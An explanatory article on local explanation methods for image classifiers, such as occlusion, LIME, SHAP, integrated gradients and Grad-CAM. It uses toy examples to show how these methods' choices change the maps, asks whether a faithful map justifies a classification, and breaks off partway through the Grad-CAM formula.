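# Local explanations of image classifications and whether they justify each decision

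## What it means to explain one image classification

An image classifier is a trained function that takes a picture and returns a numerical score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design built on small local filters, to tell 1,000 classes apart using 1.2 million photographs. The network's top answer was right for about 60% of the validation pictures. Many later classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate them to one another through a mechanism called attention.

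With either design, the answer comes from a calculation too long for anyone to read. A local explanation is an attempt to identify which parts of one picture contributed to the result. Most are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure, the explainer, produces them after training for a classifier that was not designed to provide explanations. The explainer usually produces an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as one number per input feature for one target class. Red usually marks features that raise the class's score, and blue marks those that lower it.

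Before running an explainer, someone has to choose which score to explain. It can be the class's logit, which is the raw output of the last layer, or its probability, which the softmax function computes from all the logits. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the probability of "bicycle" therefore also depends on the other 999 logits, and it can rise because the logit for "motorcycle" fell. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason when they generated images to fit a class.

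Someone also has to choose which class to explain. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the explainer LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a picture. Its top predictions were "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. They made a separate explanation for each class. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard.

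An explanation also depends on the choice of feature, the unit of the picture that receives credit. A feature may be a pixel, a square patch or a superpixel (a group of similar neighbouring pixels). This choice limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

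A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all images, while a local explanation covers a single decision. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) argued for local explanations in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, when most methods still took what they call an "ensemble view". In one of their examples, which uses flower measurements instead of pictures, a classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The explanation for *Iris setosa* was that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for *Iris virginica* that they are larger. Looking only at the overall effect of petal size mixes these opposite reasons together, and they may partly cancel.

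### Three meanings of "local"

So far "local" has meant only that the explanation concerns one image. Researchers also use the word to describe the range of inputs around that image used to produce the explanation, but they have quite different ranges in mind.

In the narrowest sense, explaining a classification means measuring how fast the bicycle score changes when each input value in the photograph changes by a tiny amount. The list of these rates is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues built their saliency maps from it by taking the largest absolute rate among each pixel's colour channels. These maps show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which differs from how much each pixel contributed to it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small regression problem. For variables with a simple linear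 effect, the gradient was about one throughout, so it could not show how much each variable had added to a particular prediction.

In a wider sense, explaining a classification means describing how the score changes when parts of the picture are removed. Someone greys out the sky in one copy, the saddle and the front wheel in another, runs the classifier on all the copies and looks for the parts whose presence goes with a higher score. LIME works this way and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The explanation depends on how the copies are edited. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a picture with grey squares of different sizes, only the larger squares gave a map that focused on the main subject.

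Under the third meaning, the explainer compares the photograph with a baseline, a reference image that need not resemble it and may be black or blurred, and divides the difference between the two scores among the features. If the shares add up to the score on the image minus the score on the baseline, the map satisfies completeness. A feature at its baseline value counts as absent, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) notes that the user chooses this value. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They chose all zeros for handwritten digits because that is the background of those images, but a street photograph has no such obvious baseline.

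Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show that slopes and baseline comparisons can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose that capital in ten years equals 1.05 times investment one plus 10 times investment two. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in investment two. Now suppose that someone has put $100,000 into investment one and $1,000 into investment two. Compared with a baseline of investing nothing, investment one accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and investment two for $10,000. Both rankings are correct because slopes measure the effect of adding a dollar, while the baseline comparison measures the contribution of the money already invested.

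Papers use the word "local" differently. Ancona and colleagues reserve it for the slope and call the baseline comparison "global", although that comparison also concerns a single input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows a similar usage and recommends comparing the two kinds separately. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) uses "semi-local" for methods that need a reference point. All of these methods are local compared with the ensemble view.

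*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both a weak form of the slope requirement and completeness. This is because a linear score over D pixels has D weights plus one constant, while a map has only D numbers.

### The two-wheel example

A toy classifier makes the differences exact. Let a and b stand for how visible the front and rear wheels are, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and let the bicycle score be min(1, a + b). One fully visible wheel already gives the maximum score, so a second adds nothing. The photograph shows both wheels fully, so a = b = 1 and the score is 1. The baseline shows neither, so its score is 0.

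Shrikumar and colleagues use the same case, drawn as a small network, to argue against methods that rely on gradients or on hiding one feature at a time. They call this saturation, meaning that the inputs have already raised the score to its maximum.

In the photograph, a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1, so fading either wheel slightly leaves the score at 1. The gradient, or slope, of the score is therefore 0 for each wheel. Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their gradient explanation becomes zero wherever the probability is flat.

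If we completely hide either wheel, the other still gives a score of 1. Hiding one wheel at a time therefore gives each wheel 0, which means that the classifier can do without either one as long as the other remains.

A feature's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which features can be put back into the baseline. Two wheels can be put back in two orders. In each, the first wheel raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each wheel comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This is how much a wheel adds on average when the other is equally likely to be present or absent.

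*Integrated gradients* fades both wheels in together, from 0 to 1, and averages the slope of the score along the way. The slope for each wheel is 1 until the halfway point, when the two half-visible wheels together bring the score to its cap, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, which is each wheel's share of the rise in score during that particular fade.

The four masks show neither wheel, only the front, only the rear, or both, and their scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The linear formula that best fits these scores, weighted equally, is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, where a and b are 1 if the front and rear wheels, respectively, are visible and 0 if they are hidden. Each 0.5 is the average score with that wheel visible (1) minus the average with it hidden (0.5). The formula misses all four scores by 0.25, and for the full photograph it gives 1.25, which this classifier can never return.

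Two calculations give 0 and three give 0.5 for the same wheel in the same photograph. Covering this wheel alone leaves the score unchanged, but covering both wheels drops it to 0. A reader would therefore be wrong to take the 0 to mean that the wheels did not matter, or the 0.5 to mean that covering this wheel halves the score.

A second classifier, which requires both wheels, makes the problem worse. Its score is a times b, a formula that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses as a running example. It also gives the photograph with both wheels a score of 1.

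| Calculation | Each wheel's number if one wheel is enough | Each wheel's number if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Hiding one wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unweighted linear fit, four masks | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three methods that divide the credit sensibly give each wheel 0.5 whether the classifier needs only one wheel or both, so a person who sees only those scores cannot tell whether covering one wheel would change the answer. The two methods that look useless on the original classifier do distinguish these cases.

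The 0.5s also depend on the choice of baseline and weighting. If the baseline is a picture that already shows the front wheel, the original classifier scores 1 on both pictures, so there is no difference to divide and the Shapley values and integrated gradients fall to 0. If each hidden wheel divides a copy's weight in the linear fit by ten, so that copies near the photograph count for more, the 0.5 shrinks to about 0.09. It approaches 0 as the weighting favors nearby copies more strongly.

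Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right for the table above, where every entry is an exact answer to some question. But a map can also be an inaccurate answer to its own question, for instance because the explainer sampled too few edited copies, and on a real network nobody can check the answer by doing the sum by hand.

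### Faithfulness, plausibility and justification

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the classifier does on the given image. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. For example, a passenger asks a driver why he took the back road, and he answers that the main road was jammed. It was jammed, but he did not know that and always takes the back road, so his explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

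*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language processing, gives the two words essentially these meanings and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Such explanations are easy to accept for images, because a map that highlights the bicycle looks right to anyone who knows what a bicycle is, whether or not the classifier relied on it. Ancona and colleagues object to judging explainers by eye because people prefer maps that match their expectations, and so may penalise the ones closer to what the network does. Faithfulness is hard to measure because every test relies on some proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring it as an open validation problem for language models.

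A faithful explanation of a classification may still not justify it. An explanation describes how the classification came about, while a justification is a good reason to accept it or act on it. For example, if someone says it is ten past three because the kitchen clock shows that time, the clock reading explains why she said it. But if the clock stopped last night, the reading is no reason to believe her.

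The guitar picture is a similar case. If the classifier answered "electric guitar" because of the fretboard, then the map explained a wrong answer. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that this should still increase trust in the classifier, since the error was not unreasonable. They may be right, but whether to trust the classifier is a separate question from whether there is a reason to accept "electric guitar" for this picture.

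A decision can also be justified without being explained. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) uses the same distinction. Its example of an introspective explanation is "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", while its example of a justification mentions the bird's red eyes. A birdwatcher can check the eyes, but the sentence would fit the photograph just as well if the classifier had relied on the water.

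### The claim and the steps it needs

People often hope for all of this from attribution maps without distinguishing the parts. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining individual predictions as a solution to the problem of whether to trust them. In their example, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards "flu" and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and uses this to decide whether to accept the prediction. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), whose subtitle begins "Justifying Decisions", pairs written justifications of answers about images with maps of the relevant regions.

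The strongest version of the idea is that every classification can be justified by its own map. This holds for a given picture only if all of the following are true.

1. An explainer can compute a map for this picture, once someone has fixed the score, the class, the features and, where the method needs one, the baseline.
2. The map is faithful to what the classifier does on this picture.
3. The map supports some definite conclusion about the classifier, such as "one wheel would have been enough".
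4. That conclusion gives a person a good reason to accept the class.

In the toy example, the numbers are exact but the conclusion drawn from them can be wrong, because 0.5 and 0.5 fit two classifiers that behave in opposite ways when a wheel disappears. With real photographs, the numbers themselves can also be inexact. Claiming a good reason for every decision is also a strong claim. The network of Simonyan and colleagues ranked the wrong class first for about 40% of its validation pictures, and an explainer will produce a map for each of those answers as readily as for the right ones, so having a map cannot by itself be the good reason.

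## Explanations made by hiding parts of the image

We can test whether a classifier relies on part of an image by covering that part and running the classifier again. Explainers built on this idea need only the classifier's scores, so they work on any image classifier, even one whose inner workings are secret. They differ in how many parts they hide at once and in how they turn the scores into a map. They must all fill the hidden part with something, which causes many of the maps' problems.

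### Occlusion

The simplest version, which Zeiler and Fergus described in 2014, slides a grey square across the picture. The attribution at each position is the classifier's score for the original picture minus its score for the covered one. If the bicycle score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when the square covers the saddle, the saddle's attribution is 0.3.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen hid parts of pictures 224 pixels wide with a square 29 pixels wide. Moving the square one pixel at a time was too slow, so they moved it three pixels at a time, which still required 4,356 runs of the classifier (66 × 66 positions) for one map. Squares of different widths, from 5 to 53 pixels, produced different maps of the same picture.

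Occlusion hides only one area at a time, so it misses parts that can stand in for each other, such as the wheels in the toy bicycle classifier example.

### LIME step by step

LIME hides many areas at once, in random combinations.

1. Cut the picture into superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random subset of superpixels hidden.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score of the class.
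4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

In symbols, x is the original picture, z is a copy, f(z) is the classifier's score on it, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The linear formula is g(z′) = w · z′, where w holds one coefficient per superpixel. LIME looks for the g that minimises

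L + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

L is the weighted sum of the formula's squared errors over all copies. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω keeps the explanation short because it is infinite if more than K superpixels have a non-zero coefficient. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K superpixels with Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K by least squares. They used K = 10 for the guitar picture. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them around ten minutes.

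"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear formula if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the picture. It proposes measuring how well the formula predicts the classifier's scores for the copies with hidden parts, and telling the user the result. That would be a useful warning, but a picture with a few highlighted superpixels does not include it.

The downloadable LIME program differs somewhat from this description. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed its default settings mathematically in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* By default, LIME makes 1,000 copies of the image and gives each superpixel in each copy a 50% chance of being hidden, which means being filled with its own average colour. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, instead of Lasso. Users usually look at the five largest positive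 coefficients.

The program computes a copy's distance from the original using the list of 1s and 0s, so the copy's weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden. A copy with the bicycle hidden is as close to the original as a copy with the same number of sky superpixels hidden. Under the default width, a copy has weight 0.98 if a tenth of its superpixels are hidden, 0.50 if half are, and 0.02 if nine tenths are. But coin flips almost never hide as few as a tenth or as many as nine tenths. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the copies hide between 40 and 60 of them. The "local" explanation of a photograph therefore describes how the classifier behaves on pictures with about half their superpixels missing. The procedure in the original paper also drew the number of visible superpixels at random, so it included some nearly complete copies.

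### How the settings change a LIME map

A narrower kernel should make the explanation more local, but it also makes the fit depend on a small fraction of the copies. At the default width of 0.25, a copy with 40 of 100 superpixels hidden counts about twice as much as one with 60 hidden. At a width of 0.1, it counts almost 70 times as much. Garreau and Mardaoui show that with a very wide kernel, each coefficient becomes the average score with the superpixel visible minus the average with it hidden, as in the unweighted fit for the two wheels. This difference is easy to interpret, but it isn't specific to pictures close to the original.

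The number of copies matters because the subsets are random. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to this randomness. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They made five maps of each photograph, each from a different random batch of 500 copies. The five maps of a photograph differed even though only the random seed had changed.

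Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. The number of copies they prove sufficient grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width in the program. At the default width, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, since the theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary, but it doesn't show that 1,000 are enough either.

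The choice of superpixels can change the coefficients by a surprising amount. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as one would want. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets roughly 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide, so two superpixels get about a half each and four get about an eighth each. The coefficient is halved even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. The same detector and picture can therefore yield a coefficient of 1 or about 0.125, depending on how the segmentation program divides the image.

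*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on real biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly. Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas that a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. This agreement is evidence of how plausible the explanations are to people, not of how faithful they are to the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes segmentation failures on noisy images, partly covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and lets users draw superpixels by hand. Doing so can repair a bad outline around a skin lesion, but it also puts the user's idea of what belongs together into the explanation before the classifier has run.

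Even with a good segmentation, an explanation can miss an important region if the fill is too similar to it. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. An evenly coloured superpixel, such as one on the yellow side of a school bus, barely changes when the program fills it with its own average colour. Its coefficient is therefore near 0, and the explanation could leave it out even if the classifier gives its pixels large weights.

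They also compared LIME with integrated gradients, which fades a picture in from a baseline. To do this, they added up the integrated gradients values within each superpixel. For a one-layer network on tiny pictures, the two methods chose almost the same top five superpixels. For Inception-v3 on ordinary photographs, the methods shared only two or three of the five on average. This overlap is well above chance, but the two explanations would look noticeably different to a user.

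### Shapley values, SHAP and RISE

LIME's coefficients need not add up to anything. In the shape example, four superpixels with an eighth each total only a half, while the score rises from 0 to 1. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, fix this by treating the regions of the picture as players who jointly produce the score. Let n be the number of regions and v(S) the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of region i is

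φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The second bracket is what the region adds to S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four axioms:

- *Completeness*: as before, with the fully hidden picture as the baseline.
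- *Symmetry*: two regions that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a region that never adds anything gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its values are the sums of theirs.

For the detector whose shape covers four superpixels, each superpixel gets a score of 1/4. LIME gives each about 1/8, and occlusion gives each 1 because hiding any one of them turns the detector off.

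SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of explainers that apply Shapley values to machine learning. The axioms, sometimes taken as a reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, determine how to divide v but not how to define it, and a classifier has no score for a picture with regions missing. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

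There are two ways to average out the hidden features. The *interventional* value, E[f(x_S, X′)], keeps the visible regions of the photograph, fills the rest from randomly drawn pictures X′, and averages the scores. The *conditional* value, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the score only over pictures that match the photograph in the visible regions. Filling with one fixed baseline is a special case of the interventional value. The two values agree in general only if the features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly dependent.

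Suppose a classifier's "heron" score is 1 if a beak is visible and 0 otherwise, so legs don't affect it. Half of all pictures show a heron with both beak and legs, and the other half show neither. The score to explain is for one of the heron pictures.

Under the interventional definition, the score with nothing visible is 0.5, because half of the random fills contain a beak. Showing the legs leaves the score at 0.5 and showing the beak raises it to 1, so the beak gets 0.5 and the legs get 0. Under the conditional definition, showing the legs alone raises the score to 1, because every picture with legs also has a beak. The beak and the legs then get 0.25 each, although the classifier doesn't use the legs.

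The interventional answer describes this classifier better, but to get it, the explainer had to run the classifier on pictures of herons with legs and no beak, which never occur. A real network's scores on such pictures may be erratic. The conditional answer avoids these pictures but credits regions the classifier ignores. I see no definition that avoids both problems when regions always appear together.

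Computing the Shapley formula exactly requires the classifier's score for every subset of regions, and n regions have 2ⁿ subsets. For 50 regions, that means about 10¹⁵ runs of the classifier, which would take about 36,000 years at 1,000 runs per second. Explainers therefore estimate the values by sampling. One way is to reveal the regions one by one in a random order, record how much each changes the score, and average the changes over many orders.

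KernelSHAP uses LIME's regression but weights the copies of the image differently. A copy with k of the n regions visible gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of n. This weight is largest for copies that show almost everything or almost nothing. If the regression covers all subsets and exactly matches the classifier's output for the full image and for the image with every region hidden, its coefficients are the Shapley values. If it uses only a sample of subsets, the coefficients are estimates and change with the random seed, as LIME's do.

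Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE in 2018. It covers many copies of the image with random soft-edged masks and gives each pixel the average score of the copies, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. It needs neither superpixels nor regression. If RISE and LIME used the same on/off masks and the same fill, and LIME used a very wide kernel, they would rank regions identically, because both rankings would depend on the average score when a region is visible. A RISE map cannot mark evidence against the class, because an average of probabilities cannot be negative.

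### What to put in the hole

A CNN needs a value for every pixel, so a method that hides part of an image must fill the gap with something. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little relation to its content. They changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so the main cause was the black squares themselves rather than the lost evidence.

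The colour used to fill hidden patches affects the maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random ones would.

Agarwal and Nguyen found the same problem when parts of the image were hidden with grey. Of 100,000 copies that LIME made from 200 photographs, about 20.5% had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom) as the top answer. In one photograph of a freight car, the probability of that class fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, but to 0.003 when LIME greyed out much of the background and left the car in place. Their explanation for why LIME's maps change with the random seed is that the regression has little variation in scores to fit if nearly every copy scores close to 0, whatever it hides.

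The user wanted to know about the classifier's decision on a photograph. Such a map may accurately show how the classifier treats partly greyed-out copies of that photograph, but cameras don't produce images like those.

Agarwal and Nguyen tried filling the hidden part of the image with an inpainter, a generative model that paints in content to match the surroundings. To see how well different fills remove an object, they cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and ran Inception-v3 on the results. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photographs, 26.4% when blur replaced the bird, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Blur therefore seems to hide the bird poorly. Noise lowered accuracy the most but looks nothing like a photograph, so low accuracy alone does not make a fill good.

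They then put the inpainter into three explainers and tested them on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The third, MP2, blurs a growing set of pixels until the class's probability falls to chance. Localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box drawn from the map fails to match the object. The deletion score measures how much probability the class keeps as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. Lower values are better on both measures.

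| Explainer | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

Every score improved, but the gains in localisation were small, and localisation tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Deletion scores improved, falling by 11% to 14%, but that test blacks out pixels, so it has its own filling problem. Inpainting also made the maps more consistent overall when the random seed or the size of the square changed, although LIME was more consistent with grey than with inpainting on pictures of mostly birds and medium-sized objects.

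Realistic fills bring back the problem with the heron's legs. When the square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car and the probability stayed at 0.840. The map therefore gives that part almost no credit, even if the classifier relied on it, because the inpainter could reconstruct it from the rest of the picture. The inpainter's fill is in effect one sample from the pictures that the conditional value averages over. The inpainter is also limited by its training. When the researchers gave it a bird and asked for a new background, it put feathers and beaks in the scenery.

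With a vision transformer, an explainer can avoid using a fill by deleting some of the image patches and running the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues found that when they did this, a small vision transformer usually gave the same answer or a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. Retraining can also make a CNN less sensitive to black patches. ResNet-50 changed its answers much less often after they retrained it on pictures with half the patches missing. But retraining produces a different classifier, and a map of that classifier does not explain a decision the original made.

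### Searching for the regions that carry the score

Much recent work replaces random subsets with a search for the few regions that are enough for the model to predict the class. A greedy search starts from an empty picture, adds the region that improves the result most, and repeats until it has ranked every region. With 64 regions, it tries 2,080 sets.

If each added region always helped less than it would have helped earlier, a classic theorem would guarantee that the greedy choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the theorem does not apply to the objective these explainers commonly use. That objective rewards a set of regions both for restoring the score when visible and for lowering it when hidden. As regions are added, the gains can shrink on one measure and grow on the other. In the two-wheel classifier, showing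 a second wheel adds nothing, but hiding a second wheel takes the score to 0. The paper's own method, also called PhaseWin, discards weak candidates early, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square.

Greedy search can also miss regions that are useful only in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TRACE. It draws many random sets of k regions and runs the classifier on each set, with a baseline image filling in the rest. It keeps the best-scoring sets, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. The best set it finds can serve as the explanation or as the starting point for a greedy ranking of all regions.

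They tested TRACE on CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text, which can classify a picture by comparing it with class names. Their main measure is the insertion score, the average class score as regions of the picture are added back to the baseline image in ranked order. On correctly classified ImageNet pictures cut into 64 regions, greedy search alone scored 0.8431, while greedy search started from TRACE scored 0.8679 with fewer runs of the classifier. On ResNet-101, a CNN, the score rose less, from 0.8407 to 0.8478, and the number of runs per picture fell from about 4,080 to 3,730.

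In the same comparison, however, the deletion score worsened from 0.1301 to 0.1420 on ResNet-101, and from 0.0462 to 0.0718 on CLIP RN101, a version of CLIP built on a CNN. Apparently, the regions that restore the class fastest are not quite the ones whose loss removes it fastest. On CLIP RN101, PhaseWin needed only 1,790 runs, compared with 4,080 for greedy search, but its insertion score was also lower, at 0.5691 against 0.6677.

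High insertion scores are also partly to be expected, because these searches choose regions that raise the classifier's score on partly blank pictures, and the insertion test measures the same score on the same kind of picture. A search through thousands of such pictures may find one that the classifier scores highly for reasons that have little to do with the original photograph.

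## Explanations read from gradients, activations and attention

Hiding parts of a picture to explain its classification takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the classifier. Someone with access to the network's internals can usually get a map from one or a few runs by reading its gradients, its activations (the outputs of its inner units) or, in a transformer, its attention weights. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 explainers on eight networks. Occlusion took 11 seconds per map on average, while most methods that read the network's internals took between 20 and 60 milliseconds.

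### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient map is

M(x) = |∂F(x)/∂x|,

where x is the picture and F(x) is the score of the chosen class. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, computes all these slopes in a single backward pass. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 input values, so nudging them one at a time would take as many runs.

The map measures sensitivity, so it misleads anyone who reads it as a list of the evidence for the class. Both wheels got a gradient of 0 in the two-wheel example. The same can happen to the main object in a real network, and the map then highlights whatever still has a nonzero gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a photograph of a fireboat as an example of gradients highlighting irrelevant features.

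Guided backpropagation gives sharper maps by removing negative values as it works back through the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method therefore cannot show evidence against a class.

Plain gradient maps also tend to look speckled, because the slopes can differ a lot between two pictures that look the same. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture N times and averages the gradients:

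M(x) = (1/N) Σ ∂F(x + εᵢ)/∂x, where each εᵢ is noise with standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is across noisy copies of the picture, and the user chooses the standard deviation of the noise, σ. Suppose the noise changes the visibilities of the two wheels, a and b, independently, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1. Each wheel's SmoothGrad value is then the probability that a + b falls below 1. This is practically 0 for σ = 0.1, about 0.08 for σ = 0.5 and about 0.24 for σ = 1. A reader who does not know σ could take the same wheel in the same photograph to be irrelevant or fairly important.

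SmoothGrad is usually recommended with 50 noisy copies of the image, which requires computing 50 gradients. Nishankar and colleagues report 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad and 32 for a single plain gradient. Averaging several gradients should not be faster than computing one, so these two timings seem unreliable.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which fades the picture in from a baseline x′, has this general formula:

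IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to pixel i during the fade, and the factor in front is the total change in that pixel's value. Their product is the pixel's share of the rise in score.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate it to within 5%. This makes the method far slower than a plain gradient, and it takes about half a second per map in the 2026 timings. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check each map for completeness and to take more steps if the total is off. This is one of the few checks that need only the one picture, but it verifies only the total, and two maps with the same total can divide it quite differently among the pixels.

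Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, so it does not justify choosing a straight line. The original argument for the straight line was that no other single-path method always treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove new versions from different axioms.

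Shapley values average over many paths and can give a different answer from integrated gradients. Suppose the score is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective.

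The choice of baseline can distort the explanation more. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black picture, because it shows no objects and scores near zero. But each pixel's attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − xᵢ′, its difference from the baseline. This is 0 for a black pixel, so a bicycle's black tyre would get no attribution even if the classifier relied on it.

Dark grey pixels can get an attribution with a misleading sign. Suppose a classifier uses dark tyres as evidence of a bicycle, and its bicycle score falls by 1 for each unit of brightness in a tyre pixel. A tyre pixel of brightness 0.1 gets −0.1 with a black baseline (brightness 0), as if it counted slightly against "bicycle", and +0.9 with a white baseline (brightness 1).

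In the same paper, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to compute attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The insides of lesions got negative attributions and the rims got positive ones, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. That may be right, but someone would have to repeat the calculation with other baselines to rule out that the signs result from the black one.

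### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM starts from the activations of a late layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer has many channels, and each channel is a coarse grid that records where some pattern occurs. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

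It then adds up the weighted channels,

Mᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ),

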